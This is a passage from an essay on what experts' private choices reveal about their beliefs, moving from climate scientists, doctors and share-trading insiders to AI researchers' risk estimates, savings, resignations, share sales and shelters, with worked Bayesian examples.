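The experts did make some sacrifices. In the previous year, 29% had skipped a work event because of its carbon footprint, compared with 5% of the other academics. For the same reason, 38% had chosen another way of travelling, compared with 17%, and 44% paid at least occasionally to offset the emissions from their work flights, compared with 26%. These are self-reports, only 14% of the people invited took part, and people who travel more have more trips to skip. Even so, a nearly sixfold difference in skipped events is hard to explain if the experts were indifferent.

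They may also have had an audience in mind. Whitmarsh and colleagues cite research showing that the public finds climate scientists more credible if they cut their own emissions. A scientist might therefore give up flying partly to persuade other people, which would make her choice weaker evidence of how bad she expects climate change to be.

In a second study, Whitmarsh and colleagues gave some researchers information about the harm aviation does. Those researchers were then more inclined to say they would fly less and to support workplace policies against flying, but the experiment measured only intentions. Whitmarsh concluded, in Cardiff University's *Climate scientists fly more than other researchers, first global study suggests*, that "knowledge alone is not enough to change workplace travel". This is convincing for flying, where the knowledge gives people almost no selfish reason to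 act. Knowledge may have more effect where experts stand to gain personally from acting on it.

Choosing where to live can protect people whatever everyone else does, as when they choose a house on high ground. In 2021, the journal Nature sent an anonymous survey to the 233 living scientists who wrote a major report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. According to Scientific American's *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021), 92 replied. Six in ten of them expected temperatures to be at least 3°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100, and just under half said global warming had made them reconsider major decisions such as where to live and whether to have children.

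Nature's survey had no comparison group, but the polling company YouGov (2022) later put some of the same questions to 1,000 American adults. Global warming had made 41% of the scientists and 32% of the Americans reconsider where to live. For having children, the figures were 17% and 18%. The scientists were much more likely to call global warming a crisis (88%, against 61%), but the two groups differed much less on these two decisions.

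The comparison is rough. The scientists came from many countries, and there were so few of them that the nine-point gap may be partly due to chance. The questions also asked whether people had reconsidered a decision, which someone can do without changing it. Many senior scientists may have decided whether to have children before they were worried about the climate.

Mouhamadou Bamba Sylla, a climate modeller from Senegal, said he was planning to build a house for his family far from the sea, on land unlikely to flood. Someone who believed the forecasts would do this, and the plan benefits Sylla directly. Paola Arias, a climate scientist in Colombia, said she had thought hard about having children and decided against it. Her choice is harder to interpret, because people may decide against children to spare them a harsh future, to limit emissions, or because they did not much want them anyway.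 In Scheffler's thought experiment, too, people who expect humanity to end soon lose interest in having children, although their own lives are safe.

### Doctors as patients

Doctors know more about medicine than their patients do, and they gain directly from looking after their own health. If patients ignore medical advice mainly because they don't understand it, doctors should follow it more often than other people.

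In 2021, Michael Frakes, Jonathan Gruber and Anupam Jena compared the care that American military doctors received as patients with the care that other military personnel received. The doctors were only slightly more likely to get care that experts consider valuable and to avoid care that experts consider wasteful. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the researchers suggested that even well-informed patients usually defer to whoever is treating them. If so, the care a doctor receives reflects her own doctor's beliefs as much as it reflects hers.

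*A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) linked prescription records for almost 6 million people in Sweden to a register of families and examined whether patients followed 63 official guidelines on medicines. For each guideline, the study identified everyone it applied to, such as people who had just had a heart attack, and checked which drugs they bought. Swedish patients pay little for medicines, so money was not a serious obstacle.

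Patients without a doctor in the close family followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time. Similar patients who were doctors, or had a doctor as a partner, parent or child, followed them 50.6% of the time. The gap was larger for doctors themselves, at 8.4 percentage points. The comparison adjusts for income, education, age and place of residence, and adding several measures of health barely changed the result.

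Some guidelines protect people other than the patient, which partly explains the gap. It was widest, at 5.2 points, for antibiotics. Swedish guidelines recommend starting a child with a respiratory infection on a drug that kills a narrow range of bacteria, because heavy use of broader drugs breeds resistant strains. A doctor whose own child is ill may believe in resistance and still want the broader drug, much as a climate researcher may believe in warming and still fly.

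For drugs to avoid in pregnancy, where the patient's own baby is at risk, the gap was only 2.1 points. It was smaller for drugs that pregnant women should never take than for those they may take when clearly necessary. Doctors and their families seem to depart from a rule most readily when they think it is weak or benefits someone else.

But the gap persisted even for guidelines with the strongest evidence, so weak guidelines can't fully explain it. Doctors may know something about their own case that a general rule leaves out, or they may be overconfident. Finkelstein and colleagues can't tell which, though they cite other research in which patients did worse when doctors departed from prescribing guidelines.

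Medical knowledge also failed to help in a case where only the patient stood to benefit. Guidelines recommend that people still take statins, which lower cholesterol, a year or more after a heart attack. Only 53% of patients without a doctor in the family bought them at that stage, and about the same share of patients with one did. Some patients probably had side effects, and others may have tired of taking a pill for a danger they could no longer feel, so the low figures don't show that half of these families thought heart attacks were harmless.

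### Routine and informative share trades

Company directors and senior managers know more about their firms than outside investors do, and American law requires them to report trades in their own company's shares. Investors study these reports for clues, but executives sell for many reasons. One who gets much of her pay in shares may sell some every year to pay school fees or to avoid having all her wealth in one company.

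*Decoding Inside Information* (2012), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Lukasz Pomorski, gives a simple way to set such sales aside. Among insiders who had traded in each of the previous three years, it classes those who traded in the same calendar month every year as routine and the rest as opportunistic. The rule uses only past trades, so an investor can apply it before knowing what will happen to the share price.

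Routine trades predicted almost nothing about later prices. A strategy that copied the irregular trades of opportunistic insiders earned about 0.82% a month, or roughly 10% a year, more than its risk would justify. Both groups of insiders had similar access to information, but only the irregular trades tended to reflect it.

Suppose a finance director has sold 1,000 of her company's shares every March for six years. When she sells another 1,000 in the seventh March, investors learn nothing about what she expects, because she would have sold them anyway. If she sells 10,000 in September, they have some reason to worry, but irregular trades are informative only on average, and she may be selling for a personal reason, such as paying for a divorce.

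The method needs no comparison group, because each insider's past behavior shows what she does when she has no special news. The same distinction between routine and informed trades applies to employees of AI companies who sell their shares.

### When a private choice is informative

An expert's private choice is better evidence of what they believe when there is a comparison group, the expert benefits personally from acting, acting takes little money or effort, no one is watching, and the expert is free to act. Most real choices fail at least one of these conditions, though not always the same one.

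Without a comparison group, observers can mistake ordinary behaviour for a sign of belief. If Cheng and colleagues had looked only at the managers, they would have seen people buying second homes during a boom, which well-paid people often do. By comparing them with analysts, who had similar jobs, they could see that the managers bought more. A comparison group is also a first step towards estimating a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an action is if a person holds the belief than if she does not.

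People's choices reveal their beliefs more clearly when acting on those beliefs benefits them privately. When a researcher cancels a flight to reduce emissions, the choice reflects both beliefs and generosity, and an observer can't separate the two. The observer learns even less if the researcher takes the flight. When Sylla builds on high ground, his family gains if he is right about the sea, so his concern for strangers hardly matters.

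When people skip an easy precaution against a serious loss, they probably think the loss is unlikely, have not thought about it, or prefer not to. The managers who bought second homes could have protected themselves simply by not buying. Taking an easy precaution is weak evidence of belief, as with the travellers who avoided Japan because of a comic book. An action that requires a large sacrifice is stronger evidence, such as the Martinezes' decision to leave their jobs and spend their savings before Harold Camping's date. But failing to make a large sacrifice is weak evidence of disbelief, because the sacrifice itself may deter people.

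An audience can push people's choices in either direction. A banker may keep her shares so that colleagues don't think her disloyal, and a climate scientist may give up flying so that the public will trust her. An observer who doesn't know what the audience wants can't tell which way to correct for its influence. A manager could buy a second home without anyone at work knowing, but a large house can also be a way of showing off, so even that choice was not entirely private.

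Freedom to act is the easiest condition to overlook, because a person who had no choice looks the same as one who chose. An Australian academic who flies to a conference in Europe can't take a train instead. A sick doctor may take what her own doctor prescribes, and the low rate of preventive surgery among Polish women with BRCA variants probably had more to do with their doctors than with their beliefs. The managers were freer than most, since a person who already owns one home can sell a second, or decide not to buy one, without disrupting her life.

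Even when all five conditions are met, one person's choices are not enough to show what that person believes. When 400 managers are compared with the analysts, personal reasons for moving house, such as a divorce, an inheritance or a school place, largely average out if they are about as common in both groups. But any one of those reasons could fully explain why a single manager bought a beach house in 2005.

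## What people who build or study AI say and do

Evidence about people who build or study advanced AI comes mostly from interviews, online posts and company filings, and the people in it usually volunteered or were noticed by a reporter. It shows what some of them say and do, but not how common any of it is. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, could look up what 400 bankers had done with their homes, including the many who had done nothing.

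Lab insiders work, or have worked, at companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They see new models before anyone else, and many own shares in these companies. Safety researchers outside the companies mostly work for nonprofits or universities, and their income depends less on how fast AI advances. Nate Soares counts as an outsider here because he left Google in 2014, years before today's kind of model existed.

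### What they say they expect

Several people have put a number on the danger, but the numbers refer to different events and different periods.

| Person | Position | Event | Chance | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Insider, leads alignment science at Anthropic | AI causes human extinction | Over 10% | Within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | Insider, research scientist at Google DeepMind | AI leads to human extinction | At least 10% | No date given |
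| Dario Amodei | Insider, chief executive of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | No date given |
| Nate Soares | Outsider, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Humanity does not last another decade | Over 50% | Within ten years |
| "Henry" | Outsider, researcher at a small safety lab | AI becomes powerful enough to threaten everyone's survival | About 50% | Within a few years |

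Hubinger posted his estimate in September 2026, according to Franzen's column *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), which argues that such fears are exaggerated. Nanda gave his in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Amodei gave his at an Axios event in September 2025. Henry is the pseudonym of a man whom Rob Price of Business Insider interviewed in 2025 for a report on how people in Silicon Valley were preparing for powerful AI. The Chinese writer 不懂经 republished Price's report in translation in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026).

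Henry's 50% is the chance that AI could threaten everyone, so his estimate of his own chance of dying from it may be much lower. Hubinger's estimate implies a hazard of at least 1% a year, and Soares's at least 7%. By the saving benchmark, someone with Hubinger's view has little reason to put less into a pension, while someone with Soares's view has a fairly strong reason to.

Other insiders have given warnings without numbers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within a day or so, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But "could" is consistent with a 1% chance or a 60% chance, and Coxon was describing his colleagues' beliefs as well as his own.

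Palisade's videos have the same weakness as evidence about the whole workforce, since a nonprofit that wants to warn the public has no reason to film people who aren't worried. A survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in late 2023 drew on a broader group, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the median answer was 5% or 10%. Hubinger and Nanda are therefore well within the normal range for their field, at least as it was then. But only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, AI has improved a lot since, and the survey covered the whole field rather than the few leading companies. Its questions also didn't cover the respondents' own pensions and plans.

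The public has become worried too. Franzen cites a September 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research, a firm aligned with the Democratic Party, in which 64% of about 2,300 respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI. Even if the true figure is somewhat lower, worry alone does little to distinguish AI researchers from other people.

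### What lab researchers say in private

People may speak differently when their employer or the public is listening. The journalist Jasmine Sun tried to get round this by interviewing researchers at the leading AI companies off the record. She spoke to each for about an hour, and they included friends, acquaintances and strangers. Qureshi (2026) discussed the results with her in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

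Sun asked AI researchers what advice they would give an ordinary American 17-year-old who gets average marks and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. They expected few jobs to be left for such a person. The vast majority of the people Sun knows across the industry also expect mass job losses within the next few years. Fewer expect extinction, although some of the researchers think there is a chance of it.

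Many people who build AI continue because they think the benefits, such as cures for disease, are worth a painful transition. Many also believe that someone will build superintelligence even if they don't, and that they can influence it best from inside a leading company. Some expect great disruption and want money so that their families can own a share of what comes after it.

A smaller number don't much mind whether people stay in charge. One influential person told Sun he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun doesn't think this view is common inside the companies. But it complicates any comparison of beliefs with actions, since a person who expects machines to replace humanity and is content with that has no reason to stop them.

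Off-the-record interviews remove some of the pressure to perform, but nobody else can check them, and Sun chose whom to talk to. She also describes opposing pressures on what people say. In Silicon Valley, "doomer" has become an insult for anyone thought too pessimistic, which gives worried people a reason to keep quiet. But for about five years, AI companies talked a great deal about danger, partly to attract talented staff and investors. An outsider reading a researcher's public estimate can't easily tell which pressure was stronger.

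### Saving less

Soares has not contributed to the 401(k) from his job at Google for about ten years. Savers usually can't withdraw money from a 401(k) before the age of 59 and a half without a penalty, so someone who expects a short future has an obvious reason to stop contributing. However, his estimate of more than 50% dates from the autumn of 2026, and he may have had a different figure in mind when he stopped in about 2016. He also hasn't resigned himself to the outcome. "I do everything I can to stop this eventuality," he said, according to Gioino.

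Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason for not thinking much about retirement funds. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong 2025), he says he expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw on them, if people are still around. His reason covers both a transformed future and a shortened one, so he can conclude that the money won't matter without deciding which is more likely.

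Among lab insiders, the best-known case is Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and later wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which rapid AI progress can end in human extinction. He stopped saving for retirement in 2020, when he was 28. This was two years before he joined OpenAI, so nothing he learned there can explain the decision. By 2025 he had considerable money, much of it from shares, and told Price that he planned to have less every year. He also said many other AI researchers he knew were doing the same, though Price doesn't give a number.

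Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that he had stopped saving for retirement because he thought general AI was close. He found it hard to imagine leaving his savings untouched until he was 60, when he expected the world to be very different. He did not say that he expected to be dead by then.

Elon Musk, whose businesses include the maker of the Grok models, said in January 2026, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," because "It won't matter." *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expects AI and robots to produce so much that people can have whatever they want, though he also warns of social unrest and a loss of meaning. Soares also sees no point in saving for retirement, but his reason is that he expects nobody to be alive to spend the money. Musk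 was advising other people, and because he is the richest man in the world, how he provides for his own old age is weak evidence of what he expects.

### Saving more, or carrying on

Other people have reacted to the same prospect by holding on to their money. Haroon Choudery, who used to analyse data at Facebook and now runs an AI start-up, told Price that the next few years might be the last chance to build wealth for his children. The son of a taxi driver, he came to the United States from Pakistan at five and expects it to become much harder to rise as he did. Massey Branscomb, an executive at an AI hedge fund, thinks that people who don't get a central position at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic may lose their jobs for good.

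David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is sceptical of sweeping predictions about AI. He warned Price that clever people in the San Francisco Bay Area who live together and read the same forums can find it hard to abandon an extreme view. Yet he has increased his own savings because AI makes the future uncertain. An observer who identified believers by changes in their savings would wrongly include Thorstad and miss a researcher who firmly expected transformation but saved as before.

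Members of LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI, disagree about what to do. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a discussion from about 2022, one programmer described abandoning an extreme plan to retire early and starting to spend more. Another member had stopped planning for retirement. A third thought that AI would either go well or kill everyone and that preparing for either outcome was little use, but kept a broad index fund in case money still mattered afterwards. A fourth was planning a trip to Thailand he had long put off, but was still building up savings because he felt anxious without them.

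Annapurna (2026) put the question to the forum again on 18 November, in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* The first two members to reply argued against stopping. One, who had become more careful with money, pointed out that a person who thinks there is an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%. The pension arithmetic supports this, but such a person can save less. With a 20% chance of needing the money, the planner in the earlier example would save 17 of every 100 dollars instead of 50, or 31 if she strongly prefers a steady standard of living. The other member argued that anyone who expects a permanent underclass should try to stay out of it, which is no reason to run down savings.

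Most of the people in these threads follow AI rather than build it. Those who described their work in 2022 included a doctor, a programmer and a physicist who was moving into AI safety. The people in the threads chose to answer a question about changing one's life because of AI, so the threads probably leave out people who had never thought of doing so.

### Leaving and staying

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, he gave up shares that he would have started to receive two months later. Headlines reported that he had given up his equity, but none of it had vested, because staff have to stay for six months before any shares become theirs to keep. The value of the shares isn't publicly known, but Anthropic went public about ten weeks after he left, so the sacrifice was probably large. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He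 still has equity from his earlier job at OpenAI.

Coxon's stated reasons concerned the companies' conduct as well as the chance of extinction. He accused both companies of being more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would under pressure. Someone who agreed with him about the chance of extinction could still have trusted the company more.

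Kokotajlo took a larger known risk when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected the refusal to cost him vested shares worth about 1.7 million dollars, most of his family's wealth, but OpenAI later dropped the condition and he kept them. He had already stopped saving for retirement when he refused, so losing the money may have mattered less to him than to a colleague who expected to need it at seventy.

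Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and cited safety concerns. According to the Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'*, two other researchers, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, announced at about the same time that they were leaving to start new ventures. A count of departures from Anthropic that month would therefore mix a protest with two ordinary career moves.

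Several people have left AI companies but kept working on AI. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution. He argues that companies doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". Rosie Campbell left OpenAI in 2024, by her account more because she found it harder to shape the technology's direction from there than because her view of AI's danger had changed. She now runs Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems might deserve moral concern.

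Others have given warnings and stayed at their companies. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said in his Palisade video that the leading companies are racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Nanda gave his 10% estimate while working at DeepMind, and Hubinger gave his while working at Anthropic. All three work on making AI safer, so believing it is dangerous is also a reason to do their jobs.

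Soares puts the chance of catastrophe within a decade above 50%. But when Coxon got in touch shortly before resigning, Soares suggested that he think about organising his coworkers instead, which would have meant staying at least for a while. Soares later said he was very glad that Coxon had ignored him.

### Shares, lock-ups and gifts

Selling shares is harder to interpret than leaving a job, because until recently most staff could sell only when their company arranged it. In February 2026, Anthropic was planning to let some employees sell shares at a valuation of at least 350 billion dollars, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Staff sold less than investors wanted to buy, which SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026) interprets as optimism about the company. Employees may also have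 been waiting for a better price on the stock market. They would have been right to wait, since November's initial public offering, at 83 dollars a share, valued Anthropic at about 1.1 trillion dollars.

Not everyone could sell freely after Anthropic's stock market listing. Companies usually impose a lock-up, a period after a listing when existing owners may not sell. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), current and former staff, along with directors and officers who were not founders, could sell up to about 315 million shares from the first day of trading, 18 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) adds that a cap limited these sales to 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. If the 315 million shares are that 10%, the group holds about 3.2 billion shares and rights to shares.

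More shares become available on 15 December, on three dates in January and February, and after the company's annual results. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. An employee who still owns nine tenths of her shares in early December 2026 may therefore not be allowed to sell them. Nobody outside the company knows how many shares employees sold on the first day. In total, 857 million shares were traded, but that total doesn't show who sold them. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) also provided for some existing owners to sell shares in the offering itself.

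These shares can be worth far more than an employee's 401(k) contributions. In 2026 an American under 50 can put up to 24,500 dollars of pay into a 401(k). An employee whose shares were worth 2 million dollars at the offering price would have gained about 128,000 dollars by the close of trading on 20 November, when the price was 88.30 dollars. That gain is more than five years of maximum contributions. If she has stopped paying into her 401(k) but kept the shares, she is still saving a great deal, whatever she says about retirement.

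The largest financial commitment by insiders is a pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to donate 80% of their equity. At the last private share price, their stock was worth about $99 billion and the pledge nearly $80 billion, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. At the offering price about three weeks later, the pledge was worth $112 billion. It is "voluntary, revocable", according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, so the founders can still drop it.

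The pledge may owe little to their forecasts about AI. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, recalls that during a car journey as doctoral students, he and Amodei discussed which charities do the most good. The company also matches staff donations, including donated shares, at up to three to one, so a wave of donations would partly reflect the match.

### Shelters

Henry, the outside researcher who gave AI a 50% chance of threatening everyone's survival, donates a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits and has given up dating to concentrate on the work. He told Price that he was also building a shelter against a virus engineered by an advanced AI or with its help. He planned to buy a grow tent, keep its air pressure higher than the pressure outside, and stack professional-grade filters in front of the air intake. With three years of food, the shelter would probably cost less than $10,000.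 He later decided to buy land in California and build something more permanent.

He asked Price not to use his real name because people look down on "preppers", especially if the disaster never happens. Other researchers may also keep food and filters at home but prefer not to tell a journalist. Price also interviewed Ulrik Horn, an entrepreneur in Stockholm who sells ready-made shelters for $39,000 and already had advance orders. Horn's business depends on other people's fears, so it doesn't show whether he shares them.

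The most quoted remark about shelters is from Ilya Sutskever, who told his team in 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.) He added that entering it would be optional. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) takes the remark from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, for which Hao relied on people who were in the room.

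Reports of the bunker often leave out Sutskever's reason for wanting it. He thought governments would want AGI so badly that the scientists who made it would need protection. That is different from expecting AGI itself to kill everyone, which a bunker would do little to prevent. Hetzner and Ivanova don't report that OpenAI ever built one. Sutskever left in 2024 and started another company to develop superintelligence. Hao also quotes a researcher who was present and counted Sutskever among the people who think AGI "will bring about a rapture".

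### Children

Lab insiders have spoken publicly in much less detail about having children than about money. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced the birth of a son in February 2025 and said a few months later that his children would never be smarter than AI. In 2023 he had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A parent can expect AI to become smarter than people without expecting it to kill them, and Altman has given no sign that he sees a contradiction.

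A doctor in India gave the clearest reasoning in a reply to the 2022 LessWrong thread. He worked neither for an AI company nor on AI safety. He thought it more likely than not that he would be dead by his forties. He still fully intended to marry and have children, though he accepted that they would probably not live past childhood. He said he would rather have had five years of life than none, and he thought a child of his would feel the same. Scheffler expected people who foresaw the end of humanity to be less inclined to have children, but this man drew the opposite conclusion from a similar belief. The belief did affect his other plans, as he was avoiding medical training that would take more than ten years.

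### Missing data

These reports don't show how common it is for AI researchers to stop saving for retirement. If the leading companies employed 10,000 people in total and 1% of them had stopped, that would be 100 people, and a journalist needs only three or four for a story. A journalist could write the same story if 40% had stopped. Several of Price's most striking interviews were with people who neither build nor study AI, such as a cryptocurrency writer and a venture capitalist.

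Unlike the study by Cheng and colleagues, these accounts have no comparison group. Plenty of people in their twenties and thirties pay nothing into a pension, and well-paid people in other industries also quit suddenly, travel or build shelters. To find out whether AI makes a difference, a survey would need to ask staff at the leading AI companies and similar engineers elsewhere the same questions about savings, work and family, and how likely they think a transformed or shortened future is. YouGov found second thoughts about having children about as common among ordinary Americans as among climate scientists, whose doubts had looked like an effect of expert knowledge before that comparison.

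Company filings will provide somewhat better evidence over time. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, American law requires its directors and senior officers to report their trades within two business days, so their sales will be visible whether or not they talk to a reporter. But the method that separates routine sales from informative ones needs three previous years of trading, so nobody can apply it to Anthropic before 2029. Ordinary researchers don't have to report their trades.

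## What an AI insider's behaviour shows about belief

When an AI researcher stops paying into a pension, anyone who hears about it learns something about what she expects. How much they learn depends on how many researchers who expect nothing unusual have also stopped. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, takes this into account:

odds after seeing the action = odds before × likelihood ratio

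Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70. The likelihood ratio here is the share of believers who take the action divided by the share of other people who do.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that an insider expects an AI catastrophe within ten years. Suppose also that 40% of insiders who expect one have stopped saving for a pension, as have 10% of other insiders. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. If she has stopped saving, the likelihood ratio is 40/10, or 4, so the odds that she expects a catastrophe rise from 30:70 to 120:70, a probability of about 63%. If she is still saving, the ratio is 60/90, so the odds fall to 20:70 and the probability drops only to about 22%.

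Counting people gives the same answer. In an example group of 100 such insiders, 30 expect a catastrophe, and 12 of them have stopped saving. Of the other 70, 7 have stopped. So 12 of the 19 who stopped are believers, but so are 18 of the 81 who still save. Most of the believers still save, and a critic who called them insincere for it would be wrong about 18 people.

Observers who start from different views will still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Someone who began at 5% should move to 17% on hearing that the researcher has stopped saving, and someone who began at 70% should move to 90%. A second action may add less evidence than it seems to. If she has also cancelled her life insurance, the observer can't multiply the odds by four again, because a person who is short of money might do both.

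### A money test for a distant catastrophe

Harold Camping's followers chose $5 at once over $500 in four weeks, which was strong evidence that they expected the world to end that month. The same test would not detect AI researchers' beliefs about catastrophe. A 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years is a hazard of 6.9% a year, or about 0.5% over four weeks. Someone who would otherwise accept $5 in four weeks instead of $5 now should ask for about three cents more. Ordinary differences in patience change the amount people ask for by several dollars, which would hide the effect.

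The belief would show in her answer if the delay were longer. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years, she should demand twice as much to wait that long, so $3,000 instead of $1,500 in place of $1,000 now. But an unusually impatient person would give the same answer, and so would someone who expected AI to make money worthless or who doubted that the researchers would still be around to pay. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenters would need a comparison group and would have to ask each person directly what they expected.

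### What each action is worth as evidence

The table ranks eight actions that people cite as signs of what insiders believe. The percentages are guesses that illustrate the order. Every row starts from a 30% chance that the insider expects a catastrophe within ten years.

| Action | Believers who do it | Others who do it | Chance she is a believer if she does it | Chance if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
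| Quickly gives most of her money to AI safety work | 5% | 1% | 68% | 29% |
| Stops saving for old age | 40% | 10% | 63% | 22% |
| Leaves a lab and gives up valuable shares | 6% | 2% | 56% | 29% |
| Builds a shelter | 4% | 2% | 46% | 30% |
| Decides against having children | 30% | 20% | 39% | 27% |
| Moves somewhere remote | 3% | 2% | 39% | 30% |
| Takes out a long mortgage | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
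| Keeps her shares when she could sell | 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |

A rare sacrifice can identify a believer, but its absence is almost no evidence of disbelief, because most believers don't make it either. Only the pension row in the table gives much evidence both when people act and when they don't. Critics who ask why worried researchers haven't all sold their homes and moved somewhere remote are therefore relying on the least informative evidence in the table.

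Nate Soares and Elon Musk give opposite reasons for not saving for retirement, so an empty retirement account doesn't show whether its owner expects to be dead or rich. Stopping contributions also changes little for a lab insider. A commenter on a forum post about joining Anthropic put the company's offers to mid-level engineers at about $550,000 a year, and the 401(k) limit of $24,500 is about 4% of that. Observers would learn more from whether an insider has stopped saving altogether.

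An AI insider's mortgage is very little evidence of what she believes about the future. Someone who expects extinction has a reason to borrow as much as she can for as long as she can, since a borrower with a 30-year loan at 6.5% has repaid only about 15% of the principal after ten years. Someone who expects rapid growth to push up interest rates would also want to lock in a fixed rate now. Someone who expects AI to take her job should avoid the debt. And most people who take out a mortgage just want a house. Stronger evidence would be an insider with plenty of cash who borrowed the maximum anyway and spent the cash she kept.

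Whether people plan to have children is hardly better evidence of what they believe about the future, as the comparison of climate scientists with ordinary Americans suggested. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. When readers asked why he would accept shares in the company, he said one reason was that he might have children.

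An insider's decision to keep or sell company shares is even harder to interpret, because the chance of extinction reduces the expected value of every investment by the same proportion. Suppose she expects the shares to triple over ten years if humanity survives, and an index fund to double. If she gives survival a probability q, a dollar in the shares is worth 3q to her on average and a dollar in the fund 2q, so she should prefer the shares whether q is 99% or 10%. Selling them would suggest that she expects a short future if she spent the money on a long holiday, but not if she bought other investments.

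Share sales can also be misleading evidence of what employees believe. An Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith believed that many colleagues had used the proceeds of earlier sales to exercise options, buying more of the company's shares at a price fixed in advance so that they could donate more later. And Anthropic's lock-up still prevents many people from selling. Canelakes reports that it can last 180 days for most holders and 365 for the co-founders.

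Leaving a company is better evidence of belief when the leaver gives up something valuable, but it may show distrust of the employer rather than a higher estimate of the danger. People also leave to start companies, or because they are exhausted or already rich. The leaver's next job helps to distinguish these motives. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI smarter than any person. His move fits that belief better than a move to a start-up would.

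A shelter is useful only in a disaster that some people survive, such as an engineered epidemic or a period of unrest. Building one is therefore evidence that someone fears such a disaster, and slight evidence against the belief that AI will kill everyone. Californians may also want one because of earthquakes. In an interview, according to Gioino, Soares recalled C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on the atomic bomb, in which Lewis wanted people to be playing tennis when the bomb came, not cowering. Soares would want them to be lobbying their governments for treaties when the end came. Moving house is also ambiguous evidence, because someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe has reason to move towards the San Francisco Bay Area, where the work is, not away from it.

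The timing and recipients of an insider's gifts are better evidence of her beliefs about AI than their size. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its matched share donation scheme, but generous people would join whatever they expected from AI. Much of the money may sit for years in donor-advised funds, which hold donations until the donor picks a charity and have no yearly minimum payout. One of Carlsmith's readers objected that a philanthropist achieves nothing if the world ends before the money is spent. An insider who expected catastrophe within a few years should give as soon as she can, mostly to efforts to prevent it. But lock-ups and taxes are good reasons for delay, so slow giving is only weak evidence that a donor expects no catastrophe soon.

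People do some things for an audience. *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) mentions a report that AI researchers have taken up smoking to signal that they expect AI to cure cancer before cigarettes kill them. A researcher who smokes at a party may only be joking, unlike the carriers of the Huntington gene who went on smoking.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

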